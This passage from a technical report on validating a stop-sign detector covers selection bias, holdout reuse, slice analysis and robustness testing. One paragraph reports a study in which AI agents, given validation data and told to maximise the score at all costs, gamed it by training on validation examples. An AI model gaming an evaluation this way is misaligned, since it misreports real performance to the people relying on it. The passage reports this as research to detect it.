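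Hawkins's team starts from a YOLO network ("you only look once", a widely used type of object detector) with parameters from the autonomous truck, and trains it further on the training dataset. After each pass through the data, they record and plot the average loss on both the training and the validation dataset. The training loss usually keeps falling, while the validation loss falls, then flattens, and often rises again as the network starts to overfit.

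Early stopping keeps the version from before the validation loss began to rise. The training software saves a copy of the parameters after every pass, stops when the validation loss has not improved for perhaps ten passes, and restores the best copy. Stopping at the first bad pass would be too early, because the validation loss fluctuates from one pass to the next. In the earlier invented example, the detector missed 5% of the separate signs after 20 passes and 8% after 60, so the developers would keep a version from around pass 20.

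The developers then change a setting and train again. Hawkins's team uses mix-up, which trains the network on blends of two images, and a learning rate scheduler, which changes the size of the learning steps during training. In other rounds, developers might try a larger network or more images of fog.

For these small decisions, the loss is a better guide than the number of missed signs. A good detector may miss three signs in 2,000 approaches, and a drop from three to two is almost no evidence that the detector has improved. The loss also reflects how confident the detector was about the other 1,997. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, found that tuning on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, was generally more robust than tuning on accuracy. The pass criterion should still count missed approaches.

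The last setting is the operating threshold. The developers run the trained network once, save its confidence scores, and calculate the misses and false alarms at every possible threshold. The stop-sign criterion fixed the threshold at 0.40 in advance, which works if the team expects to use one network. But a confidence of 0.40 from one network may correspond to 0.55 from another. A team comparing different networks would do better to fix a rule in advance, such as "the lowest threshold that keeps false stops within the limit", and record the resulting threshold for each candidate.

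### What the gap between the curves shows

A large gap between training and validation error rates, such as 0.5% against 8% after 60 passes in the earlier example, usually indicates overfitting. More varied training data, a smaller network or earlier stopping may help. If the detector misses 9% of the training signs and 10% of the validation signs, it has probably underfitted, and more data of the same kind will not help much.

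However, a gap can also arise because the validation images are harder, for example if they come from a rainier city. To distinguish this from overfitting, developers can hold back some signs from the training drives and test the detector on them. If it does as well on these as on the signs it trained on, the gap comes from the data rather than overfitting. If the developers use mix-up, they should calculate the training score on unblended images, because blended images are harder and lower the score, which can hide a real gap.

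A small gap between training and validation performance shows only that the detector performs similarly on both datasets, which could mean badly on both. Leakage also produces a small gap, and so can a failure that affects only a rare condition. If 20 of 1,000 validation approaches are in heavy fog and the detector misses half of them, those misses add only one percentage point to the overall miss rate.

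### Choosing from the Pareto front

After many rounds, the team has a pool of candidates. Developers who follow AMLAS take the candidates that pass on the internal test data and pick one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto-optimal candidates form the Pareto front.

Hawkins describes plotting the models' mAP and selecting "a Pareto optimal model", which he equates with the best trade-off between false positives and false negatives. But mAP is a single number, so the best model by that measure is the one with the highest score. Paterson and colleagues plot misses (SR1) against false detections (SR2), which does produce a Pareto front, but the front usually contains several models, and the plot cannot show which to choose.

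The table gives an invented example, with 4,000 approaches, 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, and a limit of five false stops per 1,000 miles. B and C are the same network at different thresholds.

| Candidate | Threshold | Missed approaches | Misses per 1,000 miles | False stops per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 3 | 0.15 | 4 |
| B | 0.45 | 7 | 0.35 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
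| D | 0.40 | 9 | 0.45 | 2 |

Judged one at a time, all four candidates pass, since 12 misses in 4,000 approaches give an upper 95% limit of just under 0.5%. The team can eliminate D because B has fewer misses and fewer false stops. To choose among A, B and C, the team has to decide how many false stops are as bad as one missed sign. Per 1,000 miles, A has 0.2 fewer misses than B but 3 more false stops, so A is better only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false stop. B has 0.25 fewer misses than C but 0.5 more false stops, so B is better than C if a miss is more than twice as bad. B is therefore the best choice if a miss is between 2 and 15 times as bad as a false stop.

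The ratio depends on the car and its surroundings. A car that misses a sign may enter a junction at speed, and a false stop may cause a rear-end collision. Hawkins adds that unpredictable braking can provoke other drivers into sudden overtaking. On a quiet 30 mph road a false stop is mostly a nuisance, but on a fast road it could be as dangerous as a miss. Safety engineers should set the ratio, or at least a range, before they see the candidates, because otherwise the team can too easily find a ratio that favours the model it already likes.

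The team should also check whether chance could explain the difference between candidates. If A and B never miss the same sign, they disagree on ten approaches, of which A misses three and B seven. Two equally good detectors would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Comparing candidates only where they disagree reveals more than comparing their separate miss rates, because it ignores signs that are easy or hard for both. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, used a similar paired test on a photo-rating competition with 8,400 final test cases. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the leader. When the evidence cannot separate two candidates, the team can reasonably choose by speed, simplicity or other criteria, although candidates with equal scores may still behave differently on the road.

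### What the development log must record

AMLAS requires a development log that records each decision about the model's structure, learning strategy and settings, with the reasons for it. For the stop-sign detector, the log covers the choice of YOLO and its known weaknesses, the reasons for reusing the truck's parameters, the training techniques and the improvement each brought, and the reasons for the final selection. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers also care about things like cost and reusability, but want them to show that decisions made for those reasons do not compromise the safety requirements. If the developers combine techniques in a new way, they must also show that the techniques work together.

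It seems essential to add a count of how often anyone measured a model on the validation data. An assessor who sees only the winning model cannot tell whether it was the best of three or the best of 3,000, and the same score is much weaker evidence of good performance in the second case. Developers should therefore log every evaluation, including those of abandoned candidates and alternative thresholds, with the date, the data version, the result, and what they changed in response. They should also log each time someone looked at individual validation images. Software can record most of this automatically, which is more reliable than asking people to recall unsuccessful attempts.

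### The best of fifty equally good candidates

Suppose a team trains fifty candidates, each of which truly detects 95% of signs, and measures all of them on the same 1,000 encounters. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069

The highest of fifty independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the best candidate is about:

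0.95 + 2.25 × 0.0069 ≈ 0.9655

An exact binomial calculation gives almost the same answer, 96.5%. The winning candidate is no better than the other 49 and will detect 95% of signs on the road, so the extra 1.5 points are selection bias.

A confidence limit does not remove the problem if the team calculates it as though there were only one candidate. For the team to show with 95% confidence that a single candidate detector finds at least 95% of signs, the detector can miss at most 38 of the 1,000. A candidate whose true rate is just below 95% has about a 4% chance of missing so few. With fifty such candidates, the chance that at least one of them misses 38 or fewer is 89%.

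In practice, networks trained on the same photographs tend to miss the same signs, so their errors are correlated. If the candidates' scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the expected bias falls to about 0.7 points. Candidates also usually differ in quality, so the winner often really is better than average. Fifty independent and equally good candidates are therefore close to a worst case for a team that picks the highest score from a fixed list.

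Selection bias is larger relative to the true error rate when errors are rare. Suppose each of the fifty candidates truly misses 0.5% of signs. Each will miss an average of five in 1,000, but the one with the fewest misses will average less than one, for a measured miss rate below 0.1%. The team would think its detector was five or six times better than it is.

### Correcting for the number of candidates

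The simplest correction uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If there are M candidates, the probability that any with a true miss rate of p or worse gets through n independent approaches without a miss is therefore at most M × (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this below 5%, the team needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05 / M) / ln(1 − p)

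With one candidate and a limit of 1%, this gives the familiar 299 approaches. With fifty candidates it gives ln(0.001) / ln(0.99), or 688.

| Candidates | Approaches without a miss, 1% limit | Approaches without a miss, 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 598 |
| 10 | 528 | 1,058 |
| 50 | 688 | 1,379 |
| 500 | 917 | 1,838 |

The number of approaches required rises slowly with the number of candidates, because each tenfold increase in candidates adds the same number of approaches (about 230 for a 1% limit). The correction holds whether or not the candidates' errors are correlated, though it is stricter than necessary if they are.

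The same method works when a detector misses some signs. The team replaces the 5% in the exact binomial limit with 5% divided by the number of candidates. If A, B, C and D were the four left from a pool of fifty candidates, each could miss at most 7 of the 4,000 approaches instead of 12. C and D would fail, and B would only just pass.

### When each result shapes the next model

The union bound assumes that the team chose its fifty candidates before it saw any results. Real developers look at the first result, decide that the network is too small, train a larger one, and look again. The fiftieth model then depends on the 49 earlier results, so different validation images would have led to a different fiftieth model. A valid bound has to cover all the models the team could have ended up with.

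Developers can count these possibilities if the answers are simple enough. Suppose they learn only whether each new model beats the previous best, and their next step depends only on these answers and the training data. Fifty rounds of yes or no could lead to about 2⁵⁰ different models. With that number as M, a 1% limit requires 3,747 approaches without a miss, compared with 688 for a fixed list. If the team also stops after seven improvements, there are only about 16 million possible winners, and 1,950 approaches are enough. Exact scores allow far more possibilities, and counting them soon stops being useful.

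Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a holdout set (in this report's terms, a validation dataset) can make a useless classifier look accurate. They generated 20,000 artificial cases with 10,000 random features each, and gave each case one of two labels at random, with equal probability. No classifier can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half the cases for training and half as the holdout set, selected features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was about the same on both halves, over 63%, so a developer looking for a gap between the two scores would have found nothing wrong.

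Blum and Hardt describe an even simpler way to fool a leaderboard, the public ranking in a machine-learning competition. A contestant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. The leaderboard shows a good score although the contestant has learned nothing about the task. The overstatement grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions overstate the score by about ten times as much.

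No stop-sign developer would do this on purpose, but one who keeps every small change that raises the validation score and undoes every change that lowers it is doing something similar by accident.

### How much overfitting researchers have measured

Studies of ordinary machine learning have mostly found much less damage. In the best-known study, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had reused for years, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new images. According to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old images carried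 over to the new ones. Researchers therefore mostly attribute the drop to slight differences between the old and new images rather than to overfitting from reuse.

Roelofs and colleagues examined over a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during the competition, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. The researchers compared scores on the two parts and found little substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had found the same in the photo-rating competition, where 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. They suggest that people who react only to clear improvements over the previous best have little chance to overfit.

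Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect in October 2026. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks and drew 30 random combinations of settings for each search. They then compared choosing the best combination on separate validation data with choosing it on the same test data that supplied the reported score. Choosing on the test data inflated accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images, but by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with 2,767 examples.

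In one study, tuning every model on the test data barely changed the ranking. But when only one model at a time was tuned on the test data and its competitors were tuned on validation data, 18 of the 40 models moved up. A team that compares a new network after 200 rounds of tuning with an old one after five may be making a similar mistake. The study used random search, in which earlier results do not influence later settings, so it measures selection bias better than adaptive reuse.

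Schneider and colleagues studied whether tuning can make a model worse on new data even as its validation score improves. They reanalysed several large collections of tuning runs, mostly on tables of data instead of images. In about 10% of cases, the winning settings did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried. Increasing the number of examples from 500 to 5,000 cut the odds of any such loss by nearly half. They also report Schröder and colleagues' finding that larger validation sets reduce the bias from picking a winner, but that a search method that learns from earlier results can still overfit.

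AI agents can also run this kind of search. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents develop models for eight tasks, in some cases over several hundred rounds. The agents could request validation scores but could not see the data, and their models did about as well on hidden data as on the validation data. The agents did no worse when they learned only whether a model had beaten the previous best. Bertran and colleagues then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. A team that uses such agents should keep the validation images where the agents cannot read them, rather than rely on telling the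 agents not to use them.

Selecting from a Pareto front calls for caution because judging models on several criteria can require much more data than judging them on one (Allouah and Duchi, 2026, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*). With a single score, developers can react only to a new record, but with several criteria, many more models are the best at something, and each reveals a little more about the data. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a ceiling that rises with the square root of the number of models.

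Allouah and Duchi also deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks. They counted how often the attacker's model ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data. On average, this happened in 95% of trials when the attacker saw results for each task, and in 48.5% when the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The risk is probably manageable for a team that uses only two criteria, misses and false alarms, but it is much greater for a team that also studies the score for each of the 21 levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage in Hawkins's ODD.

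### Why safety data may fare worse than benchmarks

The reassuring results come mainly from large datasets. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the validation sets of individual examples held 5,000 to 50,000 each. A stop-sign team may have only 2,000 approaches, 100 of them in fog, and may check the fog result after every round. Repeated checks on such a small set risk overfitting. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning puzzles, acknowledged this risk, having reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

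Another difference is that benchmark researchers mostly want to know which model is best, and a bias that raises all scores equally does not affect the ranking. As with leakage, such a bias does more harm when a team compares a score with a fixed limit. A bias of 0.1 percentage points is small next to a 5% error rate, but it is a fifth of the 0.5% limit for missed signs.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that safety engineers look at the failures. If a detector misses a sign behind a lamp post, they want to see the image, understand the cause and collect more images of signs behind lamp posts. This is good engineering, but developers learn far more from an image than from a score, and the next model will probably detect that particular sign even if it is no better at detecting signs behind lamp posts in general. It therefore seems best to divide the validation dataset by place into two parts,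 one that developers may inspect freely and one for which they receive only scores. The inspected part is still useful for finding faults, but the team should not use it to decide whether a candidate passes.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Cost in the stop-sign example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of evaluations | Almost nothing | The team may stop before it finds a better model |
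| Give yes/no or noisy answers | No new data, some software | Developers get less detail, and noise can swamp a 0.5% limit |
| Nested cross-validation | About 1,250 training runs instead of 50 | It measures the tuning method, not the chosen model |
| Collect fresh validation data | About 3,000 miles for 598 approaches, plus labelling | The data ages as soon as developers react to it |
| Keep a sealed test dataset | The same, plus independent people to collect and guard it | It gives a fully independent answer only once |

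Developers can start by limiting evaluations on the scored part of the validation dataset to candidates they would seriously consider using. They can settle most small questions with the training data or the part of the validation dataset that they are allowed to inspect.

Restricting the scores developers see also takes little effort. In Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, developers see a new score only if the model clearly beats the previous best, and otherwise see the previous best score again. The worst-case error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout. If the training and holdout scores are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ, the developer receives the holdout score with random noise added, and the software deducts one from a fixed budget. Thresholdout prevented the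 false 63% result in the coin-toss experiment.

However, the guarantee behind Thresholdout holds only for very large datasets. Answering 50 questions to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about five million cases under the theorem, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment, and the answers could still be off by up to 4 points. That is accurate enough to decide whether a larger network helps, but not to check a limit of 0.5%. Yes/no answers seem the better choice for a small safety dataset, given that the agents in the study by Bertran and colleagues did no worse with them.

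Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. The team divides its data into, say, five parts, keeping all images of the same sign in one part, and trains five times, holding back a different part each time. The average of the five results is a steadier basis for comparing settings. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, five repetitions of this procedure cut the odds of overtuning by 38% compared with a single validation set. But the average still overstates the performance of the chosen setting, because the team used it to make the choice.

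Nested cross-validation deals with this by running the whole search inside a second loop. The team sets aside one fifth of the data, tunes and selects using the rest, and measures the winner on the fifth it set aside. It then repeats the process with each of the other four fifths. With 50 settings and five inner parts, this takes about 1,250 training runs. The method works only if software makes all the choices, because developers who see a failure in one round will remember it in the next. It therefore suits small networks and automated searches better than a large detector that a team improves by hand.

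Fresh data is the most dependable remedy, and usually the most expensive. ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023), which covers AI in health care, adopts a rule from software testing that testers must regularly change their tests and test data to keep finding defects. A team can reduce the expense by saving the fresh data for the end. If it uses the old validation data to pick one finalist from fifty candidates and measures only the finalist on new approaches, it again needs 299 approaches without a miss for a 1% limit, instead of 688. Setting these approaches aside from an existing dataset avoids more driving but leaves less data for development. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a separate selection set like this made the final models worse.

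Bertran and colleagues' work also suggests an easy check to run before the team uses new data. They summarised each winning method in a prompt of at most 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) and gave it, with the training data, to a new agent that had never seen the validation results. When the original agent had exploited the validation data, the new agent could not match its score. The check flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. A stop-sign team could ask a colleague to retrain the winning detector from a short written recipe. If the new version does much worse on the validation dataset, the original score probably came from fitting those particular images, or the recipe left out something important.

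These measures don't replace the sealed test dataset, but they make the team less likely to waste it. A team with about 2,000 validation approaches might sensibly combine yes/no answers during tuning, a logged count of evaluations, the union-bound correction for a shortlist fixed in advance, and a few hundred fresh approaches for the finalist.

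## Reading the result by condition and deciding what to do

Suppose the team settles on candidate B, which missed the sign on 7 of 4,000 approaches. The upper 95% confidence limit on its overall miss rate is 0.33%, and that rate narrowly passes even after the correction for fifty candidates. The team then sorts the misses by weather and finds that five of the seven happened in heavy fog, which accounts for only 80 of the approaches. B therefore misses 6.3% of signs in heavy fog, more than twelve times the allowed 0.5%. B fails because the pass criterion applies the 0.5% limit to each listed level of fog. If the criterion had covered only the overall rate, B would have gone to the final test.

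The number of foggy approaches in the dataset matters as much as the number of signs B missed in them.

| Misses in 80 heavy-fog approaches | Measured rate | Lower and upper 95% limits | Reading against a 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% and 3.7% | Undecided |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.06% and 5.8% | Undecided |
| 5 | 6.3% | 2.5% and 12.7% | Fails |

Eighty approaches are too few for any detector to pass. If the team treats an undecided result as a failure, it may spend weeks retraining a good model. Treating the result as a pass would mean accepting the model without enough evidence that it meets the requirement.

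### How much an average can hide

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues measured this problem in X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). One model, which looked for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), had an overall AUC of 0.87. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. But 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

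The model had probably learned to look for the tube. It therefore did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. A second model found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, and there were just 38 of those.

A stop-sign detector that had learned to rely on painted stop lines would fail in a similar way at junctions where the paint has worn away.

### Slices from the ODD and the hazard analysis

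A slice is the set of examples in a dataset that share a condition. The simplest way to define slices is to use the ODD. Hawkins's table has six conditions with 21 levels in total, and each level can be a slice. The team has to record the level of every condition for every approach, which is much easier during the drive than afterwards. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* likewise recommends marking out each relevant subset of a dataset and including the metadata to identify it.

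The hazard analysis supplies slices that a list of weather conditions would not. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, point out that the usual benchmark score counts only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and 65% visible, so it can leave out a partly hidden person directly in front of the car. They define one slice by braking distance instead. At 30 km/h, they allow 12 metres for braking, 4 for processing time and 6 for a margin and the front of the car. Clearly visible pedestrians within these 22 metres form the slice.

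By the same reasoning, stop signs that come into view late should be counted as a separate slice. The criterion requires three correct detections in five consecutive frames before the car is within 55 metres of the sign. If a sign comes into view at 60 metres, perhaps round a bend, a car at 50 km/h records only three or four frames before that point, so the detector can miss the sign in at most one of them. If a sign comes into view at 50 metres, even a perfect detector fails the criterion, and only a change to the car's design can help, such as making the car slow down before blind bends.

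Both sources depend on someone thinking of the condition in advance. Few people would have listed posture as a risk for pedestrian detection, but *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found significantly higher miss rates for pedestrians standing with their legs together, as people often do while waiting to cross.

### Searching for clusters of errors

Software can look for weak slices that nobody has thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version, which groups images by the model's internal description of them and compares the groups' error rates. Among images of collapsed lungs, 84% of the low-error group showed a drain, against 17% of the high-error group, so a radiologist looking through both groups would probably have noticed the difference. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method did not separate the known subgroups.

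*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method for object detectors that starts from descriptions in ordinary language. A language model lists situations in which the detector might fail, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and adds more from captions of the images. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each description. If the detector's errors become more frequent as the fit improves, the description counts as a weak slice.

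The researchers tested GH-ESD on a benchmark of 21 weaknesses that experts had defined from standard detectors' errors. GH-ESD produced 102 slices. A language model rated 74% of them as matching a known weakness, and rated the slices together as covering 90% of the weaknesses. A rival method that combines tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched a known weakness, and covered 71% of the weaknesses. The GH-ESD results confirmed that detectors mistook some dumpsters for trucks, but the results were inconclusive for cars largely hidden by trees because the data contained too few of them.

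These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the benchmark replaces every error outside the 21 weaknesses with a correct answer, while real results include those other errors. The default test also looks for the steepest rise in errors within any stretch of similar scores, and a stretch can contain as few as five objects, so some steep rises will be due to chance. A variant that uses rank correlation did about as well and still worked after a correction for multiple tests, so it is the safer choice.

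Finding a real weakness can help developers improve the component. After GH-ESD identified bicycles partly hidden by a person as a weak slice, the researchers retrained a detector with more weight on such images. Its mAP for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images.

Some clusters have no obvious description. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped chest X-rays by their mix of coarse and fine detail. Performance sometimes varied nearly twice as much between these groups as between random ones, and visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the variation. For a car, a similar search might show that the component performs worse on slightly blurred or heavily compressed frames.

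Like the best of fifty candidates, a slice found by such a search was selected for its measured result. The team noticed it because it contained many errors, so its measured error rate tends to be too high. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by forming groups on validation images and measuring them on separate test images. Some groups of chest X-rays had an accuracy below 60%, while most were near 90%. Dividing the same images by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group that weak.

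A stop-sign team can do the same without using the test dataset. It can look for suspicious slices in the part of the validation dataset that developers may inspect, then measure performance on those slices in the part for which developers receive only scores.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Conditions also occur together, and a detector that works in fog and in darkness may not work when it is both foggy and dark. Hawkins's six conditions can combine in 1,728 ways (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3).

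Showing a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 independent approaches without a miss. Doing this for all 1,728 combinations would take 101,952 approaches, or about 510,000 miles of driving at 200 signs per 1,000 miles. The actual limit is 0.5%, and showing that for every combination would take more than a million approaches. Collecting them in real driving would take far more miles than the sign rate implies, because some combinations are very rare.

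Even an excellent detector would appear to fail such a test. If its true miss rate were 0.1% in every combination, chance alone would produce at least one miss in about 99 of the 1,728 groups of 59 signs.

Pairwise coverage is a common way to reduce the number of combinations. The team chooses a small set in which every level of each condition appears at least once with every level of every other condition. Hawkins's table contains 183 such pairs, such as heavy rain with darkness. A single combination of all six conditions covers 15 pairs, so about 20 well-chosen combinations can cover all 183.

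The case for pairwise coverage comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that most software failures depend on one or two conditions, and nearly all on at most six. *TestifAI* (2026) describes the use of such methods in deep learning and notes that they assume most failures involve only a few conditions. That seems less certain for a detector, because several mild disturbances could add up to one it cannot handle. One of the hard cases in Hawkins's verification dataset, a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, combines three conditions. The table contains 847 triples of conditions, and 20 combinations can include at most 400 of them.

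The guarantee also depends on how the team defines its conditions, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If the stop-sign team combined rain and fog into one "weather" condition with 16 levels, pairwise coverage would require at least 64 combinations and include every mix of rain and fog at every angle of glare.

Checking a strict limit takes fewer approaches if the team pools them, counting all dark approaches together whatever the weather, then all approaches in heavy rain, and so on. Each approach then counts towards six levels, one for each condition. If the team spread its approaches evenly, 2,392 approaches without a miss would therefore give at least 598 at each of the 21 levels. Ordinary driving doesn't spread them evenly. If heavy fog made up 1% of approaches, the team would need about 60,000 to get 598 in heavy fog, so it has to make special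 trips on foggy days.

Targeted sampling means choosing a few combinations that engineers have reason to fear, and collecting enough approaches for each.

| Plan | Approaches without a miss | Limit shown | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 101,952 | 5% in each | Any realistic schedule |
| 20 combinations that cover all pairs | 1,180 | 5% in each of the 20 | More than half of the triples, and the strict limit |
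| Pooled levels, evenly spread | 2,392 | 0.5% at each level | Weak combinations can hide inside a level |
| Five feared combinations | 2,990 | 0.5% in each of the five | Weaknesses that nobody feared |

A sensible plan for the stop-sign detector would pool the levels for the formal pass criterion and add a few combinations of conditions that might cause failures. Pairwise coverage can then help find unexpected failures, using synthetic images where real ones are too rare.

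### False alarms from many slices

The more slices a team examines, the more of them will look bad by chance. Suppose a detector is equally good everywhere, and the team tests each of the 21 levels for an unusually high miss rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. At the same rate, a search through 3,666 tag combinations would produce about 183 false alarms.

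As with candidates, the simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of slices. For 21 slices, the team would flag only a result with less than a 0.24% probability of arising by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the slices from the smallest probability to the largest and finds the last one whose probability is at most 5% × (its rank / number of slices). It flags that slice and every slice ranked before it, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices to about 5%.

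Both corrections make real weaknesses harder to find. Suppose the detector misses 3 of 100 signs with severe damage. If its true miss rate were 0.5%, it would miss three or more only 1.4% of the time, but that isn't unusual enough to count as significant once the threshold is divided by 21. A safety team should still take the result seriously. Another 300 approaches to damaged signs would produce about nine misses if the true rate were 3%, and one or two if it were 0.5%.

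It therefore makes sense to investigate even weak evidence of a weakness, and to apply the correction only before announcing that the weakness is real. The correction should not be part of the pass criterion. A detector must demonstrably meet the limit in every listed condition, so adding conditions makes it harder for a bad detector to pass, and a correction that excused some failures would weaken that protection.

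### Robustness curves

A slice such as "medium fog" covers a range of conditions, and a detector may work at one end of the range but fail at the other. A robustness curve shows where its performance breaks down. To make one, developers take a fixed set of images, add a disturbance in small steps, and plot the score at each step.

Hawkins's haze plot, with its limit of 0.5, is a curve of this kind. It uses verification data, so it belongs to the later test, but developers can draw the same kind of curve from their validation images before they hand over the model. The 0.5 limit is best read as an example, since Paterson and colleagues call their matching plot illustrative.

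Paterson and colleagues write that the robustness requirement is arguably met if 0.5 is more than the car will encounter in normal operation. To check this, the team has to convert the haze level into something measurable on the road. Neither publication gives it a physical unit. In a simple model of fog, the haze level is the share of an object's colour that grey replaces:

haze level = 1 − e^(−3d/V)

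Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. For a sign 55 metres away, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 240 metres. If "medium fog" means a visibility of 100 to 200 metres, the haze level at that distance is between 0.56 and 0.81. On this model, a detector that works only up to a haze level of 0.5 would be inadequate in medium fog at that distance.

The curve is also an average over many signs. If the detector first misses most signs at a haze level of about 0.6 but a few faded ones at 0.1, the average may still look acceptable at 0.5. The team can find these early failures by recording the haze level at which the detector first misses each sign. The curve varies only haze, so it doesn't show how the detector performs when haze and low light occur together.

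Testing haze in steps leaves the levels between those steps untested. DeepCert, the tool in both publications, can cover them by proving that the classification of every image in the set stays the same below a given haze level. The proof covers only those images and that artificial haze. Paterson and colleagues add that such methods require too much computation for many of the large networks used in industry.

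### When the same input gives different outputs

A trained detector normally gives the same output each time it processes the same frame, but some components do not, such as those built on language models that generate each word partly at random. Running each case only once can make such a component look more dependable than it is.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From the number of correct answers c, the researchers estimated the probability that four runs on the same question would all be right:

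P(all four right) = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its probability of getting four out of four right is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the probabilities for the four variants gives the probability that all 16 runs in a family are right.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

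If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent across runs, it would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so in 92.4%, which means its errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

The difference matters when engineers choose a remedy, because majority voting can help with a sign that the component misses occasionally but not with one that it misses every time. If the component finds a sign in five out of six runs, and the runs are independent, a majority vote over three runs raises its success rate from 83% to 93%.

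The percentages do not apply to a safety component, because the researchers chose questions that models had already got wrong. But a team can use the same method. The team should set the number of runs in advance, report how many signs the component always misses and how many it sometimes misses, and still count each approach as one case.

### Choosing what to do next

Before changing candidate B, the team should check whether wrong labels or a dirty lens explain the five misses in fog. The team can then test B on the foggy images in its training data, which helps show whether the misses come from too little data or from a limit of the design.

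| Decision | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Pass the candidate to independent testing | It meets every entry in the criterion, including the confidence limits, and no confirmed weak slice breaks a requirement |
| Collect more validation data | No condition has clearly failed, but some have too few approaches |
| Retrain, usually with new training data | The detector does well on foggy training images but badly on foggy validation images, or keeps improving as the team adds fog |
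| Change the architecture | It also misses signs in foggy training images, or more data has stopped helping |
| Restrict the conditions of use | It fails only beyond a boundary that the car can recognise in time |
| Report the shortfall to the car's designers | It does not fully meet a requirement, or meets it only in some conditions |
| Reject the candidate | It fails in many unrelated conditions, or no remedy is practical |

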